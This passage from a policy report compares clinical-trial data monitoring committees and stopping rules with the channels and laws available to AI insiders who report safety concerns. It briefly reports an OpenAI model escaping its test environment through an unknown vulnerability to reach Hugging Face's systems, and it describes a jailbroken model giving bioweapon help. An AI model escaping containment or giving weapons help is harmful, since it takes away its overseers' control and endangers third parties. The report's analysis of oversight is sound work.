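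A worked example from the University of Washington describes a trial with 200 expected deaths and committee meetings after 58 and 110. Under the most popular curve for allocating the trial's allowed false-positive risk, the committee has used about 0.1% of that risk by the first meeting and 10% by the second. The stopping boundaries, as z-scores, are 4.00 and 2.81 at the two meetings and 1.97 at the end. The committee may add or move a meeting, but not because of how the results look. Insiders reporting AI risks would routinely break that condition, because they come forward when something looks wrong.

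The choice of stopping rule can determine whether a trial continues. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalyses a completed trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, as if a committee had monitored it under different rules. Two-thirds of the way through, the trial would have continued under an O'Brien-Fleming plan but stopped for futility under a Pocock plan, even though the estimated effect was almost the same in both cases (hazard ratios of 0.87 and 0.88). This is a good reason to choose the rule before anyone has seen results.

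### Why harm needs less evidence than benefit

Committees usually ask for stronger proof that a drug works than that it hurts people. Evidence of benefit has to persuade doctors to prescribe something new, and a small trial that stopped early may not be enough. Evidence that a new drug is harmful only has to persuade people to leave things as they are. The consequences of a mistake also differ. If a committee waits too long to stop for harm, some of the patients in the trial die. If it stops too soon, it may lose a useful drug, but patients can still get whatever treatment they had before.

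Some trials' rules require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety* is the protocol for a trial of chloroquine, hydroxychloroquine and a pair of HIV drugs. At the first look at the data, its stopping boundary was 4.33 for benefit but 2.37 for serious side effects. The planners explained that the trial's purpose was not to prove definite harm.

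Other trials set no numerical threshold for harm. *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, the protocol of a recent trial in patients with sepsis, sets a Haybittle-Peto boundary for benefit and leaves safety to the committee's judgement. Dworkin and colleagues explain why this is common. A drug can cause harm in too many ways for anyone to write a sensible rule for each, and the importance of an imbalance in side effects between the trial groups depends on how severe the side effect is and what benefit the drug might offer.

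The argument for stopping a trial on less evidence of harm is weaker when doctors already use the treatment. The finding then also has to change what they do, and they may not believe it if the committee stopped the trial on weak evidence.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and they are about four times as likely to die as survivors who don't. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppress the extra beats, and American doctors increasingly prescribed the first two during the 1980s. DeMets and Friedman write in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that hardly anyone doubted the drugs saved lives, although earlier trials had not shown it. Some doctors thought it unethical to give a placebo to a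 patient whose extra beats a drug could suppress, which made recruitment difficult.

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute paid for a trial of all three drugs and planned to randomise 4,400 patients. Doctors first tried the drugs one at a time on each patient until one suppressed at least 80% of the extra beats. They then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a matching placebo. The investigators were so confident the drugs would help that they proposed to test only for benefit, at a lenient 5% significance level.

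The trial's committee, called the monitoring board, met in March 1987, before enrolment began, and asked for a stricter level of 2.5%. Before looking at any results, it also added a matching boundary for harm, which it called advisory because the members did not want to have to wait until the results crossed it. In January 1988 the members decided to view the results under coded labels, hoping to stay objective, but they could break the code whenever they needed to.

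The board saw the first results in September 1988. Sudden death or cardiac arrest had occurred in 3 of 576 patients on "Drug X" and 19 of 571 on "Drug Y". The University of Washington calculated that the z-score was 3.43 and the boundary would have been 3.22. But the 22 events were only about 5% of the number the planners expected, and the trial was supposed to test long-term use. The board decided that it would not stop the trial, whichever group was on placebo. It did not break the code that identified the groups, and it planned to meet again in six months.

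Meanwhile the trial's coordinating centre kept a monthly tally. In late January 1989 it warned the institute that the gap had grown. The board held a conference call on 2 March and learned that Y stood for the drugs. (The University of Washington's account dates this discovery to April.) The members first thought there had been a mistake. They asked the centre to verify the treatment codes and search every clinic for unreported deaths. Staff also analysed the pills in case someone had mislabelled them.

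When the board met on 16 and 17 April, there had been 48 events, 35 of them among patients on the drugs. The z-score was 3.22, past the boundary, which was then 2.97. Nearly all the events were in patients assigned to encainide, flecainide or their placebos, so the board recommended dropping those two drugs. It told the institute the same day, and the investigators heard the next day. Drug regulators in three countries and the public were told soon after, because many patients outside the trial were taking the same drugs.

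The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) shows that, by that point, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The drugs had raised the risk of death to about two and a half times that on placebo.

Once the late reports were in, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died or been resuscitated after a cardiac arrest. The breakdown that DeMets and Friedman reprint shows that doctors resuscitated 7 of the 63 and 1 of the 26. NEJM Clinician (1991) describes all of these cases as deaths, as retellings of the trial often do, but correcting this doesn't change the conclusion.

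The board's choice of boundary made a large difference. Its spending function allowed a fair amount of the trial's false-positive risk to be used early. The April meeting came when about 16% of the expected events had happened. An O'Brien-Fleming plan with six looks would have had its first look at almost the same point, with a boundary of 5.03, and the results would not have come close to crossing it. A rule designed to prevent premature claims of benefit can therefore be poorly suited to detecting harm.

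### What did the coding cost?

If the members had unblinded the data in September 1988, they would have seen 19 events on the drugs and 3 on placebo, but the September count became 22 against 10 once the clinics sent in their missing reports. The z-score for that split is only about 2.1, and DeMets and Friedman confirm that it would not have crossed the boundary. If the board had stopped the trial in September, its evidence would then have weakened, at a time when much of the medical profession was already convinced that the drugs worked.

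Subtracting the corrected September count from the April count suggests that about 13 patients on the drugs and 3 on placebo died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest between the two meetings. The coding may therefore have led to up to about ten extra such events, and probably fewer, because a fully informed board might well have waited too, as this one later did. For the second half of the trial, the board changed the design to test moricizine alone and chose coded results again. In April 1991 it saw 12 sudden deaths in one group and 3 in the other during the first two weeks of treatment. It broke the code, found that the 12 were on moricizine, and still voted to continue for three months because the numbers had not crossed the boundary for harm. By July the count was 15 against 3, the trial had less than a 10% chance of showing a long-term benefit, and the board stopped it.

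That second delay looks harder to defend than the first. The board already knew that two similar treatments had killed people, and it put the chance of a benefit from moricizine at less than 30%.

The coding probably did its damage less visibly, by delaying the search for missing reports. If members had known in September that the 19 events were on the drugs, they would have had an urgent reason to search the clinics, but they did not ask for that search until March. They also had to find one response that would suit both possibilities. Waiting was right if Y was the placebo, because the results were then a promising early sign of benefit, but it was much more dangerous if Y was the drugs. Because the members couldn't tell benefit from harm, they couldn't require less evidence for harm than for benefit.

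The University of Washington's lecture calls coding the treatment groups "ill-advised" because members guess which group is which from what they already believe. In 1988, most cardiologists would have guessed that the group with 19 events was on placebo. Coding could at most have prevented a bias towards drugs that nearly everyone already favoured, so the FDA's preference for telling members which group is which seems right.

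### Boundaries guide the committee, and the committee advises the sponsor

A result that crosses a boundary does not end a trial by itself. Ciolino and colleagues say that committees should consider interim analyses alongside other information and generally should not treat them as binding. A drug might cross the boundary for benefit just as an unexpected side effect appears, and the committee might then want more data on whether the benefit outweighs the harm. In an earlier trial of propranolol after heart attacks, the committee recommended stopping nine months early for clear benefit. Friedman, DeMets and Hardy report in *Data and Safety Monitoring in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial* that the committee considered several statistical methods and also what the consent form had told the patients.

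This freedom has limits. Ellenberg thinks a committee should apply the criteria it agreed to unless something unforeseen has happened. If members ignore a crossed boundary only because they doubt the effect is so large, she argues, they should have asked for a stricter one at the start.

Stopping a trial early for benefit has long been controversial. Trials that stop early tend to exaggerate the effect, since a committee is most likely to stop when chance has made the drug look better than it is. Critics add that small trials don't change medical practice. Others reply that the exaggeration is usually small and that statisticians can correct for it. They also question whether it is ethical to keep patients on placebo to get a more precise estimate. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of a procedure to remove clots after a stroke. It stopped at its first interim analysis, with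 results from 174 of a planned 690 patients, and the estimated benefit hardly changed when the investigators added the 47 others who had already enrolled. This is mildly reassuring, but it is only one trial, and most of the patients were in both estimates.

The committee can only make a recommendation. Dworkin and colleagues call its role "purely advisory", and the sponsor makes the final decision. According to the University of Washington's lecture, sponsors almost always accept the recommendation.

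### Torcetrapib and the reasons sponsors comply

In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a drug that raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol. The company was counting on it to revive stagnant sales, according to Agovino's *Pfizer ends cholesterol drug trials*. The main trial compared torcetrapib plus atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, with atorvastatin alone in 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. Independent scientists reviewed the data every month, according to Global Action on Aging's *Scrutiny of Other Heart Drugs Could Grow After Failed Trial* (2006). The trial was due to run until 2009.

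In early November the committee told Pfizer that it saw no reason to stop the trial. A month later it had counted 82 deaths among patients on torcetrapib and 51 among the others, and it recommended stopping. Pfizer learned of this late on Friday 1 December, according to the medical news site Patient Care, or on Saturday, according to the company. By 4 p.m. on Saturday Pfizer had told the FDA that it was suspending the trial, and it stopped developing the drug the same day. Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) reports that nobody at Pfizer had access to the data before that Saturday.

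The shortcut above gives a z-score of 2.7 for 82 deaths against 51. Under the Haybittle-Peto rule, an interim result of that size in the drug's favour would not have been enough to stop the trial for benefit.

Outright refusals are hard to find. The nearest documented case is again the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which had pressed members of the Women's Health Initiative committee about their advice. When the institute was unhappy with a recommendation, it worked with the committee on a revised version that it would accept, according to a 2009 paper on its procedures cited by Ellenberg. Many of the experts on such committees depend on government research grants, so they may not have argued for long. These negotiations also cast some doubt on how often sponsors really comply, because a sponsor that can negotiate the advice before it becomes final will never appear to have refused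 it.

A sponsor that refused a recommendation to stop would risk intervention by regulators and ethics boards, as well as lawsuits. The FDA can halt a trial that puts patients at unreasonable risk. It may also ask for the closed minutes and can refuse to approve the drug. The ethics board that oversees each hospital can suspend the trial there. If patients died after the committee had advised stopping, their families' lawyers would have strong evidence. Ellenberg knows of lawsuits involving committee members themselves, but all were settled in confidence, so the size of that risk is hard to judge.

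A refusal would also be hard to hide for long. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current reporting standard for randomised trials, lists interim analyses and stopping guidelines among the things authors should explain. A drug company that had ignored such a warning would then have to ask doctors who knew this to prescribe its other products.

It is difficult to say which of these pressures matters most. The institute behind the arrhythmia trial needed no approval, and it still dropped encainide and flecainide, so the regulator can't be the whole explanation. Pfizer's quick decision to stop is less impressive than it looks, because the company had little to gain by carrying on with a drug that had killed patients in its main trial and had almost no chance of approval. An AI developer that received similar advice could keep selling its model.

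## Where can an AI insider take a concern today?

An AI insider with a concern has to choose alone whom to tell, and the choice affects both what they may legally say and how likely they are to keep their job. In a clinical trial, by contrast, a charter specifies before the trial starts who will bring evidence to the data monitoring committee.

*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal think tank LawAI, contains a useful test case. Safety staff at a developer find that, with a little jailbreaking (wording requests to get past a model's safeguards), their new model gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a bioweapon. The company releases the model anyway, which breaks no law. One of the testers wants the government to know.

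Before choosing a route, the tester would want to know who may use it, which concerns it may accept, what the recipient can do about them, and what protects the sender.

### Inside the company

OpenAI has published the most detailed policy on raising concerns of any frontier developer, and revised it in January 2026. Staff can go to a manager, HR, Compliance or Legal, or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous service that has been available 24 hours a day since April 2024. OpenAI (2026) says that its Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security teams handle reports of possible legal or policy violations, and that some issues may also go to the board's Audit Committee.

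AIWI reviewed the 2024 version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy and sent the company 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new version, which grew from 3 pages to 13, at least partly meets 8 of them. This score is weak evidence of how well the channel works, because AIWI is grading the policy against its own advice. It is also weak evidence of AIWI's influence, because OpenAI told AIWI that the revision had begun before the advice arrived. Still, the changes look useful. "AI Safety Concerns" are now a separate category, and OpenAI's examples include unsafe outputs, gaps in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and violations of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A report in this category doesn't have to allege a crime. OpenAI also promises to acknowledge a report within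 two business days and give an update within 30 days.

The tester could therefore tell OpenAI everything, and confidentiality is no obstacle because the company already owns the information. But the company also judges the report. Subject experts and senior leaders review safety concerns, possibly with the board's Safety and Security Committee, and in the test case those leaders may be the people who approved the release. AIWI could not tell whether the experts come from inside or outside the company, or how independent the Compliance team is from Legal and the executives. It found no way to appeal the outcome and no separate path for reports about senior leadership.

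The sender's main protection is OpenAI's promise not to retaliate. AIWI doubts that staff could enforce this promise in court beyond what the law already guarantees, since American technology companies normally employ people "at will" and can dismiss them without giving a reason. Only the policy's EU appendix requires consent before anyone shares details of the sender's identity.

AIWI also cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't show that telling the company is riskier than telling the government, because most people tell the company first, including three-quarters of the SEC's award winners. Internal reporters would therefore make up most of the retaliation cases even if both routes were equally risky.

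Individual cases are just as hard to interpret. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Outsiders can't tell whether that is true, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is itself a warning to everyone still working there.

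Anthropic has also published a policy, which, according to AIWI, covers failures to comply with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on what precautions increasingly capable models need. Such a failure may be legal, so the policy covers some conduct that ordinary whistleblower law misses. It would help the tester if releasing the model broke Anthropic's rules, but perhaps not if the rules were too weak to forbid the release.

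As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to have such policies published. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name the company. Koch also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to them. OpenAI had not committed to this when Transformer's article appeared in December 2025, and AIWI found no such commitment in OpenAI's revised policy. There is no public evidence on whether the companies' reporting channels work well.

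### California's SB 53

California's Labor Code has long protected workers who report a violation of any law or regulation to a government agency or within their company. LawAI calls this the most important existing protection for staff at frontier developers, but it doesn't help the tester, who has no violation to report. SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added protection for some reports of dangers that break no law.

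AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. Its key term is "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
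- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The tester's bioweapon concern fits the first of these. LawAI describes a case that fits none of them, in which a model gives a terrorist excellent guidance on conventional explosives. LawAI was criticising an earlier draft of SB 53, but the enacted version also leaves this case out. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so Alex Turner's objections to Google's Pentagon contract would probably not have qualified.

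SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model causing deaths after its developer loses control of it. The tester qualifies, but an engineer on another team who hears about the results probably doesn't, and neither does a contractor. LawAI reviewed an earlier draft that covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, and called that scope close to ideal. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards.

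SB 53 also helps the engineer indirectly, so "illusion" is too harsh. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking those rules now violates the law, so any California employee may report it under the older statute. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025, before SB 53 existed, that a developer could ignore its own safety policy without breaking the law. SB 53 has mostly closed that gap in California for the biggest developers, which may protect more people than the new whistleblower section does.

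Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a catastrophic risk to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists, nonprofits, or a recipient body outside government, so SB 53 would not stop a developer from forbidding its staff to contact such a body, or protect a tester who did so anyway.

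Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. They must send the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation, and share reports and responses with their officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in a report. AIWI points out that OpenAI doesn't explicitly commit in its policy to the monthly updates or the quarterly sharing. But OpenAI doesn't limit who may use its anonymous channel for these concerns, and seems to treat all staff as covered.

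The tester could go to the Attorney General, who can sue for up to $1 million per violation if releasing the model broke the company's published framework. That is not much for a company of this size. If the framework allowed the release, SB 53 provides no penalty for the release and no power to stop it. The Attorney General may send the report on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, the office must also publish a yearly summary of the reports it has reviewed, without names.

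Someone would also have to work out whether the tester is right. The model's help might be no better than a textbook, or the tester might have overlooked a safeguard that the company added before release. SB 53 does not require the Attorney General's office to employ anyone who could judge this. It permits reports to any federal authority, and some federal agencies have AI specialists, but a state law can't require those agencies to assess the reports.

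People who qualify have fairly strong protection. A developer may not enforce a contract that prevents these disclosures. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can intervene before the case is over, and the public can't obtain the report through a records request.

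### New York and the European Union

New York nearly had a broader law. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, would have protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general. In March 2026 she signed an amended version that removed these protections, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

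The amendment also deleted a ban on deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the original law, releasing the bioweapon-capable model might well have been illegal, and the tester could have reported it as an ordinary violation. The amended law doesn't prohibit the release or give the report special protection.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive safety information from the companies themselves. Companies will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office may write further reporting rules, so it could perhaps create a channel for staff later. New York employees still have the state's general whistleblower statute, which covers dangers to public health and safety. Losing the AI-specific section is probably less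 serious for them than it would be for employees in a state without such a statute.

The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, opened a whistleblower tool in late November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the people who may use it. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox through which an anonymous sender can follow the report's progress and answer the office's questions. This makes the tool much better than an anonymous letter, because an official reading a technical claim will nearly always have questions.

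The tool accepts only reports of possible breaches of the AI Act, not of dangers in general. But the Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate those risks, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. The tester could therefore argue that releasing the model without fixing the problem breached this duty. The argument would fail if the company had assessed the risk properly and taken reasonable precautions but was still wrong, and the tester may not know enough about the company's decision to tell whether this was the case.

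Legal protection against retaliation for people who use the Commission's AI Act whistleblower tool was due to start on 2 August 2026 under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Anyone who used the tool in the eight months before then had to rely mainly on its confidentiality. An engineer in San Francisco could probably use it too, since the Commission asks only for a professional connection to the provider, but might find European employment protections hard to enforce against an American employer.

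### Federal law in the United States

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies. An AI insider can go to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if the company may have misled investors, for instance by describing a model as safe when its own tests showed it wasn't. The SEC can pay a whistleblower 10 to 30% of the money it collects in a case with sanctions above $1 million. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, reports that these awards fell steeply to $60 million in fiscal year 2025, and that the SEC had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its current chairman. The Justice Department also pays for information it doesn't already have about corporate crime.

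These agencies have real powers, and an SEC rule forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to keep people from contacting the SEC. But the agencies would decide whether the company had deceived investors or committed a crime, while the tester wants someone to decide whether the model is dangerous. Trying the internal route first also carries a risk. AIWI warns that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main federal law against retaliation for reporting securities violations, doesn't protect someone who has told only the company.

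Three proposals in Congress would go further. The strongest is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, so the engineer who heard about the results over lunch would have the same rights as the tester. Either of them could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, or someone inside the company with the power to act.

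The bill protects reports of AI-related violations of federal law and of security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art system. It also protects reports of a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

That phrase comes from existing law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act has long used it for government employees who reveal dangers to public health or safety, and Illinois law uses it for all employees. LawAI shows that Illinois law, like New York's, goes beyond reports of lawbreaking, although Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only such state. The phrase sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't specify how the harm must happen. According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

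Under this standard, LawAI's explosives example would very likely qualify. A warning about an incident that Sayidali and colleagues describe might also qualify. In that incident, an OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who foresaw this could plausibly have called it a substantial and specific danger, but would have found it much harder to show that it threatened 50 people or a billion dollars of property.

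The word "specific" still excludes many concerns. A general fear that companies are racing too fast, like the one Jacob Coxon published, would probably not qualify unless it was tied to an identifiable system, practice or decision. That limit seems reasonable, since an agency can't investigate a general feeling. But it might also exclude an employee who has noticed several worrying signs and can't yet say what they mean together.

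Read strictly, the bill protects reports of a *failure to respond* to a danger. An employee who tells a manager about a newly discovered danger might therefore have less protection, because the company hasn't yet failed to respond. This doesn't matter in the test case, because the company knew about the problem and released the model anyway. A court might well read the clause more generously, but Congress could avoid the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself, as Illinois does.

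Companies can fairly object to any broad standard because, if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a competitor could obtain secrets by hiring the right person. LawAI proposes keeping the broad standard but, if necessary, protecting only reports made to a designated government office that can keep them secure. The Senate bill only partly addresses the objection. It doesn't protect disclosures to the press, but it does protect disclosures to any member of Congress, and few members have staff who could evaluate a model or store its secrets safely.

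An insider who won a retaliation case under the bill would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights. The doubled pay may be worth less than it sounds, because much of an AI researcher's income is in shares. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57% of it in equity. They think courts would probably allow people to recover lost equity, but want the law to make this explicit. The bill also does not address the risk to foreign employees, who Ganz and Koch point out may lose their visa along with their job and have to leave the country before the case is over.

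The Senate referred the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day the bill was introduced, according to the official record. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, listed no further action as of June 2026.

That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried another way, submitting nearly identical text as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill almost every year, so Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment was the proposal's best chance of a vote. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). To become law, the whistleblower text would have to be in the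 final version that both chambers agree on.

The third proposal, the Great American AI Act, includes its own whistleblower protections. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft to gather comments before introducing a formal bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so California insiders could lose some of their current protection, depending on the final wording.

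In July the sponsors moved part of the draft into a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its main contents are transparency rules, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

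None of the three whistleblower proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026, so an insider outside California, New York or Illinois may have no statute to rely on when reporting a danger that breaks no law. Courts in many states forbid firings that violate a clear public policy, and warning the government about a bioweapon risk ought to be protected. But LawAI points out that even with a lawyer's help, it is hard to predict whether a court will agree. That uncertainty may deter employees who depend on their salary.

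### Private help

Third Opinion, AIWI's anonymous question service, is open to people who work on frontier AI anywhere and doesn't require them to allege a violation. The tester could use it to ask independent experts how much help with a bioweapon would make a model too dangerous to release, without describing the model they tested or its results.

This could be valuable to someone who doubts their own judgement. It might also prevent some false alarms, since an insider who learns that a practice is normal may decide not to go further. But the experts have no power over the developer. The service's ban on confidential details helps protect its users from breaching their contracts. It also keeps those details out of any undeleted messages that a court could force AIWI to hand over.

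The tester can say more to a lawyer, who has a professional duty of confidence. However, federal immunity for sharing trade secrets with a lawyer covers only suspected violations of law. AIWI's Contact Hub connects insiders with free legal counsel, and its Defense Grants help with costs. Psst.org, another nonprofit, supports whistleblowers across the technology industry.

A good lawyer can identify which statute applies, help the tester document the problem without taking files unlawfully, and prepare for retaliation. AIWI recommends getting this advice before reporting anything serious inside the company, which seems right because legal protection can depend on the order in which someone tells people. The tester needs their own lawyer, since the company's lawyers must act in the company's interest. However, few employment lawyers could judge whether a model's answers about pathogens are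 dangerous.

### What is missing

The tester has the best options of anyone in these examples. Because they work in California, on the safety team, and their concern involves one of the few kinds of harm that SB 53 names, they can lawfully give the Attorney General confidential details about conduct that may be legal. Most insiders would not meet all three conditions, and even the tester can't count on a technically competent answer.

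LawAI and AIWI both want governments to fill this gap. LawAI recommends a designated office or hotline for AI risks, ideally in an agency that already handles sensitive information about AI security. That would give insiders an obvious place to go and companies some assurance that their secrets would be protected. Ganz and Koch add that any agency receiving such reports needs AI expertise of its own or ready access to it. They also want deadlines for responding, and cite the EU's limits of seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback. They think the main deterrent to reporting is the belief that nothing will happen.

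An office like this would do much of the recipient body's job. A body outside government could do it too, but in the United States it would first need either a law naming it as a permitted recipient or a promise from each developer not to punish staff who used it. Neither SB 53 nor the Senate bill names such a body, and OpenAI's policy includes no such promise and directs staff who want to go outside the company to government agencies.

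Leaving aside the outside assessors some developers let in under contract, no current or proposed route guarantees that independent experts will examine confidential technical details about conduct that is lawful but dangerous.

| Route | Can it hear confidential detail about lawful danger? | Who judges the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal channel | Yes | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's published policy | Yes, if the company broke its own safety rules | Anthropic |
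| California Attorney General, under SB 53 | Only catastrophic risks, from staff who work on them | State officials, with no AI expertise required |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No employee channel | Nobody |
| EU AI Office | Only as evidence of a breach of the AI Act | The AI Office, when deciding whether there was a breach |
| SEC and Justice Department | Only as evidence of a violation | Nobody; they judge legality |
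| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law) | Yes | Whichever agency or member of Congress receives it |
| Third Opinion | No | Independent experts, in general terms only |
| Whistleblower lawyers | Partly | Nobody; they advise on the law |

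## What happens when AI staff talk to outside assessors?

In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies promised to let *embedded assessors* work inside their companies. These are independent experts who evaluate a developer from the inside, under an agreed scope of access. A staff member with a concern might then work near an outsider who has the knowledge to understand it and permission to see the relevant files.

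Over the next three months, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for how they had handled sensitive information, and then let in its first embedded assessors on terms that limit which employees the assessors can talk to.

### Promises of access

Until then, outside evaluators had mostly tested models before release and through external interfaces. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the risks also depend on how a developer uses and governs its models internally, which such tests can't show. The Hugging Face incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, was an example of this kind of risk. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the incident.

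Anthropic then pledged to host evaluators with employee-level access. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), an opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, reports that on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes Altman's statement as a vow, and critics have insisted ever since that OpenAI keep it.

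Charnock and colleagues define employee-like access as access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation. They want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating problems to someone with more power to act on them.

OpenAI published a list of four areas and seven principles for outside assessors on 22 September. One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense when the assessor finds a flaw that attackers could exploit, but less sense when the finding is a bad decision by managers, which nobody could exploit.

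On 29 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments between AI companies and President Trump. According to Koch, one of its four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Trump called the commitments "morally binding".

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before those standards exist.

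### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, two days after the signing, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning readable enough for people to monitor.

OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers it dismissed "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

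The Wall Street Journal gives the fullest account of what the company suspected, as retold in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In September, a press article described the design of Astra, a new OpenAI model whose reasoning is harder for people to see. OpenAI thought someone might have leaked the details. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to an outside AI safety researcher, partly in self-deleting messages. It may have been unusually nervous about spying because an OpenAI engineer had recently been arrested for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

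The three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, in which they denied having dealt with anyone "outside the mandates of our jobs". Each has also given an account of his or her own case:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR *was* his job, and said he got no further details.
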